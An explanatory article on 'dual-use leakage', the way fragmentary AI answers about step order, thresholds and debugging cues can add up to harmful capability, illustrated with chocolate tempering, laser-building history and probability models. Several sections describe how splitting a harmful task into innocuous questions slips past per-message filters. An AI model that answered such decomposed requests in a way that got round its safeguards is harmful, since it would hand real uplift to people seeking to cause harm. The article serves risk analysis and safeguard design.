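# Dual-use leakage: how harmless-looking AI answers can add up to harmful capability

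## What is dual-use leakage?

Dual-use leakage happens when an AI system gives someone harmful capability in pieces, through answers that each look acceptable. Typically, someone describes a laboratory process to a chatbot and asks it to check the process or suggest improvements. The chatbot might reply that two of the steps should be swapped, that one setting only works within a certain range, and that a particular mistake probably caused the poor result. No part of the answer amounts to instructions for a weapon, and most people who ask such questions are presumably students, technicians or researchers doing ordinary work. But if the process could hurt people, the person asking now has a better version of it.

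The same exchange could happen over tempering chocolate, which means melting it, cooling it and warming it slightly again so that the cocoa butter sets in the right crystal form and the finish is glossy. Suppose a cook describes her method and asks why it keeps failing. An answer might tell her that the cooling comes before the last warming, that dark chocolate stays workable only in a range of a degree or two just above 30 °C, and that grey streaks mean the crystals formed badly. Each of these is a fragment, a piece of partial guidance within an answer. Someone who had never melted chocolate could do little with any of them, but the cook can use them to correct her method because she already has a pan, a thermometer and a spoiled batch.

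Knowledge is dual-use when it can be used for both good and harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or a malicious actor design a deadly pathogen. The label is broad enough that Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) applies it to AI as a whole, so calling a piece of information dual-use does not establish how dangerous it is.

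Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other sources open to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, describes how researchers try to measure it. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with an AI model and how well others do it with a baseline such as internet access alone. Studies of real weapons work could break national security laws or international treaties, so researchers often substitute harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones. Because uplift is measured against a baseline, an alarming fact that is in any textbook gives little of it, while a dull remark about why one particular batch failed may give more, since no textbook covers that batch.

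*WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how language models handle requests for information, uses a stricter test. Under its dual-use rule, an answer fails if "a harmful actor is measurably closer to their goal" after reading it, even when the content is incomplete. An answer passes only if it leaves the bad actor to supply all the key practical steps. This is close to a working definition of leakage, but it differs from uplift because it compares the reader before and after the answer, without considering what they could have found with a search engine. An answer that repeats an encyclopedia article could therefore fail the test and still give no uplift. The rule is good at catching fragments of harmful information, but a failing score is weak evidence that anyone gained something they could not have got elsewhere.

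Researchers have also defined leakage formally, as how much a set of answers raises someone's confidence in a forbidden correct answer. The word more commonly refers to the leaking of secrets in a model's working text, such as a user's private data. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) covers this second kind.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "dual-use leakage", as used here, comes from *Why Dual-Use Risk Bio Matters Now in LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion board, by Aluna Labs, a group that designs stress tests for language models. The post cites documents from May 2025, so it dates from then or later. Its central claim is that most harmful use looks like normal, helpful questions. According to the post, the answers give away details that each seem harmless but together add up to capability. It lists three kinds of detail: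 the order of steps, threshold ranges (the limits within which something works) and debugging cues, which link a sign of failure to its likely cause or remedy.

Aluna Labs gives two reasons why small leaks matter more than they used to. Developers now connect AI systems to tools, code and files, so a suggestion can quickly become an action, and users can frame a request as harmless without any effort. Biology worries the group most, for three reasons. Biological agents can spread far beyond the person who made a mistake with them, cheaper tools and services have made experiments easier, and a model can gather scattered knowledge into a clearer sequence with advice on what to do when something fails. Only the third is leakage itself, and it reduces the user's trial and error even when no answer contains a complete procedure.

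The post does not claim that a model alone is enough for high-risk work, which still requires facilities, approvals and training. It argues that these requirements hold back the hardest actions, but that helping people find ideas and fix faults slightly faster can still materially raise the risk. It does not measure that increase or give a count to support its statement that most harmful use looks ordinary.

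Its own example of an unsafe answer shows how hard such answers are to identify. A chatbot approves a process and adds, "if results are low, increase exposure until you see effect." The sentence names no substance or quantity, and it would be sensible advice for someone printing photographs. Whether it leaks anything depends on the process the user has described, so a reader who saw only the answer could not tell.

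Aluna Labs announced a second part for the following week, titled *Dual-Use Benchmark: GPT-4 Under Ambiguous Intent*. It was to give numbers, charts and methods for the group's findings that models often missed the risk on a first pass and that a short review step consistently made the same answers safe. It seems never to have appeared. Searches for the title find only copies of the first post and a different test by the same group, and a copy of the first post saved in August 2026 has no link to a sequel.

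*A Theory-Grounded Red-Teaming Benchmark (GPT-5 vs Claude Opus 4.1)* (Jay, 2025) describes a different test, in which people scored two newer models' answers to 100 adversarial prompts from 1 to 3 on four dimensions. The prompts applied psychological pressure, so they tested the models' resistance more than leakage. Jay counts as a failure a case in which GPT-5 went along with a risky premise in vague terms and named no compound. That answer may show poor judgement, but it probably gave the user little capability. The post offers the aggregate statistics only under licence. The two findings that Aluna Labs previewed therefore still have no published data behind them, and the case for taking leakage seriously has to rest on other evidence.

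### Why a check on each message can miss the sum

Developers protect chatbots partly through training. People rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they rate well. Developers also devise their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. Users see the result when the model refuses a request. Some models now instead give what developers call a safe completion, a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail.

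Filters outside the model provide the rest of the protection. An input filter checks the question before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers strengthened these filters in 2025 after they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. The report rates filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that some attacks still defeat them.

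The simplest filters score each piece of text and block it if the score passes a cut-off. Suppose a user asks five questions about a process and each answer scores well below the cut-off. The filter lets all five through, which is correct by its own standard, but it never scores them together, and the user can easily combine them. Training helps somewhat more, because a model normally works from the whole conversation and can take earlier questions into account. However, it usually has no record of earlier conversations unless the developer has built one in.

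Aluna Labs criticises keyword filters, which catch blunt requests but miss innocent-sounding ones. This criticism is somewhat limited, because large developers also use classifiers, AI models that learn from examples to recognise patterns of misuse. But even a perfect classifier would not solve the problem if it judged each answer separately, because many fragments are not dangerous on their own.

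Lowering the cut-off would catch more of them, but it would also block more legitimate requests. An explanation of why a laboratory step failed reads much the same whether the laboratory is making a vaccine or something dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem in computer security, where over-aggressive safeguards can hamper defenders because they need many of the same methods as attackers. Developers can also monitor a user's activity over time for signs of malicious use. This takes in the whole series of requests instead of judging each answer alone, but some forms of misuse are hard to detect this way too.

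### Jailbreaks and accidental exposure

A jailbreak is a technique for making a model produce an output that its safeguards would normally block. When one succeeds, a reviewer can find the forbidden output in the record of the conversation. Leakage may not produce any forbidden output, because it can happen through answers that break no rule. A developer could therefore fix every known jailbreak and still run a chatbot that leaks.

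In practice, jailbreaks and leakage overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts splitting a harmful task into innocuous parts as one kind of jailbreak, and the result is what Aluna Labs means by leakage. But "jailbreak" refers to what the user does to the safeguards, while "leakage" refers to what reaches the user. A user can cause leakage with a deliberate manoeuvre or just by asking a plain question.

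An honest user can also come across hazardous facts by accident. A chemistry student might ask why a precaution in her textbook is necessary and learn from the answer what goes wrong without it. Specialists call such facts information hazards, meaning information that may be harmful to share. The student doesn't want to hurt anyone, and the answer has very likely made her safer, but someone who intended harm could have asked the same question and received an identical answer.

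Leakage therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. It matters what the reader wants, already has and is able to do, and a chatbot usually has little evidence of any of this beyond the wording of the request. *WildSEEK* avoids this problem by scoring every answer as if a harmful actor were reading it. That makes scoring possible, but the student loses out when an answer that would have helped her fails the test.

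### Who is asking

How useful a fragment of information is depends heavily on who receives it. Arguments about AI and weapons often go wrong because the two sides have different recipients in mind.

Much of the developers' caution in 2025 concerned novices, people without scientific training, who have the most to learn. Yet the scenario that Aluna Labs describes fits novices rather badly, because a user needs a process before they can ask a chatbot to check it, and a debugging cue mainly helps someone whose attempt has nearly worked. A novice might get a first draft elsewhere, or from the chatbot itself, and then ask for corrections. They would still need to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some experts who consider these significant obstacles even with AI help.

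A trained scientist can supply most of the missing steps herself and can tell a good suggestion from a bad one, so she needs fewer fragments, and each may take her further. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI models before their release and found that they regularly steered dual-use questions towards safer answers. It still considered the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning a critical concern, partly because it had not systematically tested whether a highly motivated user could get round the safeguards. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a similar warning that experts might become able to cause destruction on a larger scale than before. The article also points out that there is little evidence to settle the matter. No AI-enabled biological attack on the feared scale has happened, and well-informed people disagree about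 how much to worry. They also still dispute whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or mainly brings novices within reach of causing harm.

A state weapons programme can be expected to have trained staff, laboratories and money, so it gains the least from a public chatbot's hints, though they might save it time. Refusals would also do little to stop it, since it could download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters, and remove the safeguards. Outsiders can say little more than this because governments often classify the relevant data, especially data on how states use AI.

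## How does a hint differ from a recipe?

An explicit recipe is a complete procedure that a reader could follow from start to finish. Completeness is only one of at least four ways in which answers differ, so an answer with more parts missing is not necessarily safer.

Completeness is the share of the procedure that an answer covers. Specificity is how exact the answer is, so a temperature is more specific than "warm it gently". Readiness for action is how little the reader has to work out before acting on the answer. An instruction to change one setting is more ready for action than a diagnosis, which leaves her to find the remedy. Fit is how closely the answer matches her own situation, including her equipment, her materials and whatever went wrong last time.

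A printed recipe can be complete, exact and ready to use, but it isn't tailored to the reader, because its author never saw her kitchen. A hint from someone who has seen the reader's failed batch may cover almost none of the procedure and still be all she needed. Aluna Labs is describing such hints when it calls the failures of language models "directional". An answer may reveal what to try next, how to interpret a signal or when to escalate.

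### Four answers to one cook

Tempering chocolate shows how the four respects can vary independently. Tempering works because the six crystal forms of cocoa butter melt at different temperatures, so a cook can remove the unwanted ones and keep Form V, which gives chocolate its gloss and snap.

The cooking site 123 Food Science gives a full recipe for dark chocolate: melt it to 46 °C, cool it to 28 °C while stirring, then reheat it to 32 °C and hold it there. A cook with a thermometer could start at once, and the recipe saves her nearly all the experimenting. But a writer in Chemistry in Australia learned from French chefs that movement and time matter as much as temperature. The recipe includes stirring, but the cook still has to find out how vigorously to stir and for how long.

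Now suppose she gets only the order: melt, cool, warm again slightly. Smithsonian Magazine's *What Physics Tells Us About Making Perfect Chocolate* explains that melting comes first because it destroys the existing crystals, and only then can the chocolatier use temperature to encourage the right ones. Knowing the order keeps a beginner from pouring the chocolate out right after melting it, but it doesn't help a cook who already follows the three steps.

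The temperature range, by contrast, helps mainly people who already know the steps. McGee (2004), in *Tempering Chocolate*, gives 31–32 °C for dark chocolate, when the unstable crystals have melted and the stable ones have not. Without the range, a cook who is missing only this number might test whole degrees from 25 to 40 °C in random order, one batch at a time. If only 31 and 32 work, she will spoil between four and five batches on average before one succeeds.

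An answer that contains only published numbers can also help when the sources disagree. CookSense's *Tempering Chocolate* gives 28 to 31 °C as the range in which chocolate stays in temper, which overlaps with McGee's range at a single degree. A cook who has read both could still benefit from being told to stay near the top of CookSense's range.

The last answer explains only the meaning of a white bloom, the pale film that can form on the surface. CookSense traces one kind to uncontrolled cooling or improper storage, which lets unstable fat crystals rise to the surface. ICCA's *Artisan Chocolate Making Courseware*, a cookery school's course book, adds that sugar can also crystallise there. The bloom therefore narrows down the causes but doesn't identify one. If the cook has mentioned that the film appeared on the day she made the chocolate, storage is an unlikely cause, and the answer can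 direct her to her cooling step so that she doesn't replace a thermometer or a brand of chocolate that was fine.

| Answer | Completeness | Specificity | Readiness for action | Fit to this cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | High | High | High | Low |
| Order of heating and cooling | Partial | Low | Medium | Low |
| Temperature range | Low | High | High, if she knows the steps | Medium |
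| Meaning of the bloom on her batch | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are rough, and the last column would change with a different cook. A reviewer who looked only for complete procedures would block the full recipe and allow the other three answers. For a cook whose tenth batch has just gone white, the answer in the bottom row may well be more useful than the one in the top row, since she probably already has a recipe.

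### The laser that nobody built from papers

Trained people can also get stuck because they lack a small detail. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in early 1970. The equipment was modest, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

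In the summer of 1971 Collins, a sociologist of science, found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He asked each laboratory for the names of others. To catch any working in isolation, he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked research grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work, but he found no more. He interviewed members of all seven laboratories and later visited the five in North America that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Success was easy to judge by whether the laser worked.

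Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Many first attempts failed even after a visit, and the builders had to go back with more questions. Another British group, outside the seven, built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it did not run, and they gave up because they could not explain why.

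The missing details were often tiny. In one case the laser's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. A member of the Canadian laboratory noticed this only because of his previous experience. In another case, the laboratory that supplied a design passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to machine them very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. A second British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The useful part of that collaboration would have been one sentence saying that the shape need not be exact.

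Collins acknowledges that his study does not prove that papers can never be enough. He chose a new, experimental field partly because it suited his argument, and he had no comparison group. The papers were also less informative than they could have been, since many of the early ones served mainly to establish who had been first, and some authors deliberately held back details. One of the Canadians said that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. A later article gave far more detail, including scale drawings and part numbers, but when an American laboratory set out to use it, its members first phoned the authors to check the tolerances.

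Two of the findings suggest opposite conclusions about chatbots. Physicists who feared competition often answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so the visitor missed whatever he had not thought to ask. A chatbot trained to be helpful tends to mention the likely fault unprompted. But people twice told Collins they had failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself. A chatbot has never built anything either. It can draw on far more written accounts than that middleman could, but it can only guess at details nobody wrote down, such as the fact that banister rail would do.

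### What can be put into words

Collins calls much of what the papers lacked tacit knowledge, an idea first put forward by the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or words. This includes both things that experts could explain but haven't, which a chatbot may well be able to supply, and things that nobody can explain, which it can't.

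Collins distinguishes five kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is knowledge that experts conceal or that journals have no room for. The second, which he calls mismatched salience, goes unsaid because the expert does not realise that the learner needs it and the learner does not know what to ask. The banister rail looks like an example. The third has to be shown, by pointing or by letting the learner feel it. The fourth is something the expert does in a particular way without realising that it matters, as with the transformer, and the learner copies it. The fifth resembles speaking a native language, which people do without knowing how.

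Text can convey concealed knowledge once someone writes it down. It can also help with mismatched salience, where expert and learner focus on different details, because a chatbot can ask the user what he did and pick out the step that matters. As a field matures, researchers become able to explain habits whose importance nobody had recognised, so a procedure can come to depend less on tacit knowledge. What people learn through demonstration and touch is much harder to replace with text. The need for tacit knowledge is a common reason for doubting that text could help with dangerous work, including weapons programmes, but how reassuring it is depends on which kind of tacit knowledge is missing.

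Collins's own example in the later paper is a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after someone sets it ringing. A Moscow group had reported extremely long times, and for about 20 years no Western laboratory could match them. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced the result. They succeeded only in the summer of 1999, after the Russian returned and worked with the team for another week. The leader of the Glasgow team recalled that the visitor would modify something slightly and the others would see an improvement. Each change was a directional hint, fitted as closely as possible to the apparatus in front of him. The case shows how valuable such hints can be to people who already have nearly everything else. But the Russian could see the apparatus and watch what happened, whereas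 a chatbot usually has only what the user noticed and thought worth typing.

### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) classifies dangerous information by the form in which it reaches people. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint for a weapon, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea that creates a risk even without a detailed specification. The idea may be all that "a suitably prepared developer" needs, since such a person can work out the details. Sometimes just learning that the thing is possible is enough. A physicist told Collins much the same about the helium–neon laser, which takes great patience to start: "Once you know it will go you can do it."

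Directional hints do not fit neatly into either category. A temperature range is a very small amount of data. The order of the steps is closer to an idea. With a debugging cue, the user supplies most of the data by describing what went wrong, and the answer only connects it to a cause.

Hints fit better into another of Bostrom's categories, the attention hazard, which arises when someone draws attention to particularly potent ideas or data, even if these are already known. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a vast search, and anyone who points him to the most promising ways shortens it. He is thinking of the choice between whole types of weapon, but a single procedure can also involve a search. The cook could change her temperature, stirring, timing or brand of chocolate, and a hint shows her which to change, even if she could have read everything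 in it elsewhere.

The words "suitably prepared" mean that the danger of an idea, like that of a fragment, depends on who receives it. Bostrom's categories catalogue the ways information can hurt people, but he left open how common or serious those harms are.

### Hard cases

A textbook fact gives little uplift on its own, but telling someone which fact applies to their problem may give more. For example, McGee's temperature range for chocolate is in print, but a cook whose chocolate turns out streaky may not know that temperature is the problem.

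An American court considered a much graver version of this in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* wanted to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine argued that the material was already public. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the judge, Warren (1979), wrote that he could not find some of the article's concepts in public sources. He added that, even where the facts were public, the author had needed expertise to tell which ones were relevant and to ask the right questions. The government had urged the court to compare the practical effects of the earlier disclosures and the new one. That is close to asking about uplift, and it seems a better question than whether a fact has ever appeared in print.

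A safety warning can reveal a threshold. If someone tells the cook that heating above about 34 °C will melt the good crystals, she learns the method's upper limit as well as how to avoid a mistake. In dangerous work, the same kind of warning could help someone who wants to cause harm, as with the chemistry student's question about a precaution. Usually it adds little, because manufacturers and regulators publish such limits for people to see, and withholding them would mostly endanger careful people. A warning about an arrangement the user has just described is harder to judge, because no label covers it. Such a warning clearly fits the user's situation more closely than a printed limit does, though what a model should leave out of it is a separate question.

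A bare yes to a user's guess contains no procedure, and nearly all of its content comes from the question, but it can still be very useful. Suppose the cook has eight equally likely explanations for her bloom and exactly one is right. If she names one and hears yes, she can discard the other seven, whereas a no lets her discard only the one she named.

Governments have long known that confirming an outsider's guess can reveal a secret. *H-bomb headaches* (Wellerstein, 2015) describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission, for this reason, adopted a policy of "no comment" on what outsiders published about nuclear weapons. Officials sometimes applied the policy badly, answering "no comment" about one paragraph but not another. *Title 10* of the Code of Federal Regulations still forbids people with access to nuclear secrets from confirming the technical accuracy of published information that they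 know or suspect is classified.

How informative a confirmation is depends on who gives it. In 1950 the Commission had several passages cut from a magazine article by the physicist Hans Bethe, although another physicist had made a similar point in the same magazine a month earlier. Bethe had worked on the secret programme and the other physicist had not, so readers could take Bethe's statement as evidence of what the programme had found. A chatbot is more like the outsider. If it agrees with most guesses, its agreement is little evidence that a guess is right, but as models become more accurate, their confirmation becomes more informative, even when they give no new facts.

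A refusal can also confirm a guess. Wellerstein notes that the article in *The Progressive* became the standard account of the bomb's design, apparently validated by the government's interest in the case. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. If a model freely discusses seven of the cook's explanations but refuses to discuss the eighth, she can be nearly sure that the eighth is correct.

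Telling a user that a path is a dead end can help him, even if a cautious model says it in the hope that he will stop. The *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985), a model law for American states by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, protects this kind of knowledge. Its official comment says that long and expensive research proving that a process will not work could be of great value to a competitor. Warren saw the same value in the bomb article. He thought that it was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide and that a country would still need a large industry and skilled scientists, but that it could provide "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He stopped its publication because he thought even a saving of time could matter with such a weapon. No appeals court ever ruled on his decision. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*,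 other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and the magazine printed the article in November 1979.

Learning that an option fails helps more when few others remain. Telling a cook who is about to put her bowl in the fridge that fast cooling produces the unstable crystals saves her one batch. If slow cooling is the only other method she was considering, it also solves her problem. A physicist with a hundred untested designs gains much less from learning that one of them fails.

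### Is all good teaching leakage?

Much of this also describes good teaching. A violin teacher listens, notices what is going wrong and suggests the next thing to change, rather than explaining the whole technique at every lesson. The Russian physicist taught the Glasgow team in the same way. If a directional hint is an incomplete answer that fits the learner and moves her forward, then every useful lesson is full of them, and a chatbot that never gave any would be useless. The objection is that the concept has no clear boundary, so a reviewer applying it would reject either all helpful answers or whichever ones happened to make the reviewer nervous.

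The usual reply is to judge an answer by its uplift, which is what it adds to the asker's other sources, rather than by whether it gives direction. This removes many cases, since a quick search would turn up plenty of directional advice. Trade secret law shows that such comparisons are workable. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, information readily found in reference books is not a secret. If someone misuses a real secret, a court can bar him from using it for long enough to cancel his "lead time", the head start he gained. In one case that the commissioners cite, the limit was the time the defendant would have needed to discover the secret lawfully. Weeks or months saved would also be a sensible measure of a hint's uplift.

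The reply isn't enough to defend the concept, though, because the music teacher also adds a great deal to her pupil's other sources, and nobody minds. Leakage differs from teaching because the resulting capability is harmful. The added value only shows how much a particular answer contributed to that capability. Harm and added value are both matters of degree, so the concept lacks the sharp boundary critics want. This makes rules harder to write, but the concept is still meaningful, just as "poisonous" is a meaningful description of mushrooms even though some are more poisonous than others.

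A more serious difficulty is that how much an answer adds depends on the reader. The commissioners give the example of a method of casting metal that is unknown to the public but well known in the foundry industry. It is not a trade secret, because the people who could profit from it already know it. If a chatbot explained the method, a foundry engineer would learn nothing new, but a newcomer with a furnace might learn a lot.

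The comparison also depends on what counts as another source. If three chatbots would all give the same hint, each developer can say that its own answer adds nothing to what the other two provide. All three could be right by that measure, even if the user has far more help than before any of the chatbots existed. Comparing each chatbot with the sources available without AI avoids this problem, but it makes a developer responsible for help that the user could have got from another chatbot.

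## How can answers that are each harmless add up?

Suppose a task has several steps and every one of them has to work. If the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances for the steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to estimate how AI might change the chance that an attack succeeds.

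If a task has six steps and a person has a 0.5 chance of completing each one, they will finish the task 1.6% of the time, or once in 64 attempts. If an AI gives them one answer for each step, and each answer raises the chance of completing that step to 0.8, their chance of finishing becomes 26%, about 17 times what it was. Any one of these answers alone would multiply the chance of finishing by 1.6, raising it from 1.6% to 2.5%. A reviewer who assessed each answer as if the user had received no others would therefore find six gains of just under one percentage point. Those gains add up to less than 6 points, but the actual gain from all six answers is nearly 25 points.

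The reviewer goes wrong because an answer adds more to the chance when the others are already in place. The first adds 0.9 percentage points and the sixth adds nearly 10, although each multiplies the chance by 1.6. Any of the six could have come last, so the sixth answer is no more dangerous in itself than the others.

### When one step stays hard

Now suppose one of the six steps has only a 0.01 chance of success and no hint helps with it. Hints still raise the other five from 0.5 to 0.8 each. The chance of finishing all six grows about tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.33%, but the person still fails more than 99 times in 100. Even perfect help with the other five steps could not raise the chance of finishing above 1%.

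The hints make success ten times more likely in this case, but the chance is still only 0.3%, and people who argue about AI and weapons can cite whichever figure supports their view. Which figure matters more depends on how many people try and what happens if one succeeds. Murray and colleagues therefore multiply the chance of success by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year and the damage from a successful attempt. If 1,000 people each try the hard task once, the hints raise the expected number of successes from about 0.3 to about 3. That increase would be trivial if the task were making chocolate, but alarming if it were making a weapon.

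Real weapons work may not have one step like this. For *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) interviewed experts on the barriers to bioterrorist attacks. Many told him that no single technical barrier now blocks every attempt, and that removing any one would not make success certain. They described several imperfect layers of defence, which is closer to six moderately hard steps than to five easy ones and one very hard one. This is expert judgement, and nobody has measured the chances.

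So far the person has had only one try. Suppose she can see which step went wrong and repeat just that one. With three tries at each step, a 0.5 chance of getting a step right rises to 0.875, and she finishes 45% of the time without any hints and 95% of the time with them.

| Six steps | Chance without hints | Chance with hints | Ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try, one hint | 1.6% | 2.5% | 1.6 | 0.9 points |
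| One try, six hints | 1.6% | 26% | 17 | 25 points |
| One try, five hints, one step stuck at 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.33% | 10 | 0.3 points |
| Three tries at each step, six hints | 45% | 95% | 2.1 | 50 points |

The person with the stuck step has the smallest gain in the table despite a ratio of ten, while the person who can repeat her steps has the largest gain with a ratio of only two. We therefore learn very little from a claim that AI multiplies someone's chances by some number unless we also know the starting chance.

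Knowing which step failed can also save a lot of work. Someone with no hints who learns only at the end whether the whole task worked will need 64 complete runs on average, or 384 steps. The six hints would cut that to about 23 steps. If she had no hints but could check each step as she went, she would need an average of two tries per step, or 12 in all. On these assumptions, finding the failed step saves more work than six hints about how to do the steps better, which is a good reason to take debugging cues seriously. The comparison assumes that she can repeat a step without losing her earlier work, which many processes don't allow.

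### What a hint saves in searching

Fragments can also save a person from trying things that don't work. Six steps can come in 720 orders. Someone who knew the steps but not their order, and tried orders at random without repeating any, would need about 360 attempts on average. Information theorists measure this uncertainty in bits. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so 720 orders come to about 9.5 bits. Learning that one particular step comes before another provides one bit and leaves 360 orders, while learning which step comes first provides 2.6 bits and leaves 120.

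Hardly anyone starts with all 720 possible orders. A cook already knows that she must melt the chocolate before she pours it. If she is unsure only about the order of two neighbouring steps, she has two possibilities, and one bit of information is enough to choose between them. The same answer can therefore save one attempt or hundreds, depending on what the person already knows.

A range shortens a search through the possible settings, as it did for the cook who was missing only her temperature. It shortens the search more when two settings have to be right together. Suppose there are ten possible temperatures and ten possible stirring times, only one of each is right, and a spoiled batch doesn't show which was wrong. She has 100 combinations to try and will need about 50 batches on average. If someone tells her the temperature, she will need five or six. If someone also tells her the time,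 she will need one.

Which of these two hints was worth more depends on the measure. The first saved her about 45 batches, and the second saved between four and five. But the first raised her chance of getting it right at the first attempt from 1% to 10%, while the second raised it from 10% to 100%, a gain ten times as large. Batches saved is the better measure for a hobbyist with plenty of chocolate, and the chance of success at the first attempt is the better measure for someone who can fail once at most.

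Saving time can also increase the number of people who finish, because fewer give up. Righetti estimates that, of the would-be attackers willing to spend one month on a biological attack, about 32% would spend three months and 8% a year. By this estimate, roughly half drop out each time the required effort doubles. If that is right, hints that halved the length of a project would about double the number of people who completed it, even if the hints taught them nothing they couldn't eventually have worked out. He based these figures on past terrorist cases and a survey of experts and forecasters, and gives wide ranges for them.

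A debugging cue reduces the number of failed repairs even if it is unreliable. Suppose a fault has eight equally likely causes and the cook tests them one by one. She will need four or five tests on average. If a chatbot suggests a cause and is right 60% of the time, testing its suggestion first and then returning to her list lowers the average to 2.6. This saves her nearly half the work, provided that she can recognise a failed repair and easily try again. A source that is often wrong is much less useful when a failed repair is dangerous or uses up something scarce.

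### Complements and substitutes

Two fragments are complements if together they are worth more than the sum of their separate values. Fragments about different steps of a chain are complements, as the six hints were. If having one fragment makes another less useful, the two are substitutes. For example, if two chatbots give the cook the same temperature range, the second answer adds nothing, except perhaps some confidence in the first.

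In Righetti's model, two factors are complements, meaning that raising both adds more expected deaths than the sum of what raising each alone would add. All the figures are his estimates. The model multiplies six factors to get the expected number of deaths per year from epidemics caused by lone attackers, which he puts at about 2,000 without further help from AI. He then varies two factors for people with a science degree. If only the share who could do the technical work rises, to 10%, the total stays below 10,000 because the other factors limit it. If only the share who would want to try rises, to one in a million, the total stays below 33,000. Raising both takes it past 100,000. He thinks the two could plausibly rise together, since an attack that looks easier may also look more attractive.

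Testers who measure one ability at a time can miss how small contributions add up. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, make this criticism of current practice, in which developers check whether a model has passed a threshold on a standard test. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and had human and simulated experts estimate AI's effect on four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Seven of the nine models showed a higher risk with AI than without, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase in all seven. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but the pattern suggests that someone looking for one decisive contribution from AI might find none and wrongly conclude that AI had no effect.

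Substitutes need a different formula, because only one of several routes has to work. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the product of the chances that each fails:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If a person can try two independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 75%. A hint that raises one route's chance to 80% raises the overall chance to 90%, a gain of 15 points. A second hint that does the same for the other route raises it to 96%, a gain of only 6 points. If the person can try only one route, a hint about the other helps only if it changes which one she picks.

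Whether two fragments are complements depends on what the reader already knows. The order of the steps and the temperature range are complements for a beginner, but not for a cook who already follows the right order. Substitutes also limit what a refusal can achieve. If a developer withholds the one fragment a chain depends on, the chain stays broken only as long as the user can't find a substitute.

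### Steps that share a cause

The arithmetic for the chain assumed that the steps were independent. This is a strong assumption for people, because someone who is good at one step of a practical task is usually good at the next.

Suppose that half the people who attempt the six steps are skilled and have a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each step, while the other half are beginners with a 0.1 chance. The average chance for each step is still 0.5. But the skilled half will finish 53% of the time and the beginners about once in a million attempts, so the group as a whole will finish 27% of the time, compared with the 1.6% that the simple formula gave using the average.

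If the beginners get hints that raise their chance at each step to 0.7 and the skilled people get none, the average for each step rises from 0.5 to 0.8, as it did before. But the group's chance of finishing rises only from 27% to 32%, so hints that seemed to multiply success by 17 multiply it by 1.2. The effect looks small in the group's total, even though the beginners' chance of finishing rises from one in a million to 12%.

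Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. When several steps depend on the same factor, such as the attacker's skill, they can add that factor to the model as a common cause. They admit that their model is still simplified. For example, it ignores the likelihood that more people will try an attack once it becomes easier. It also leaves out routes to success that nobody has thought of, and this omission would tend to make their estimates too low.

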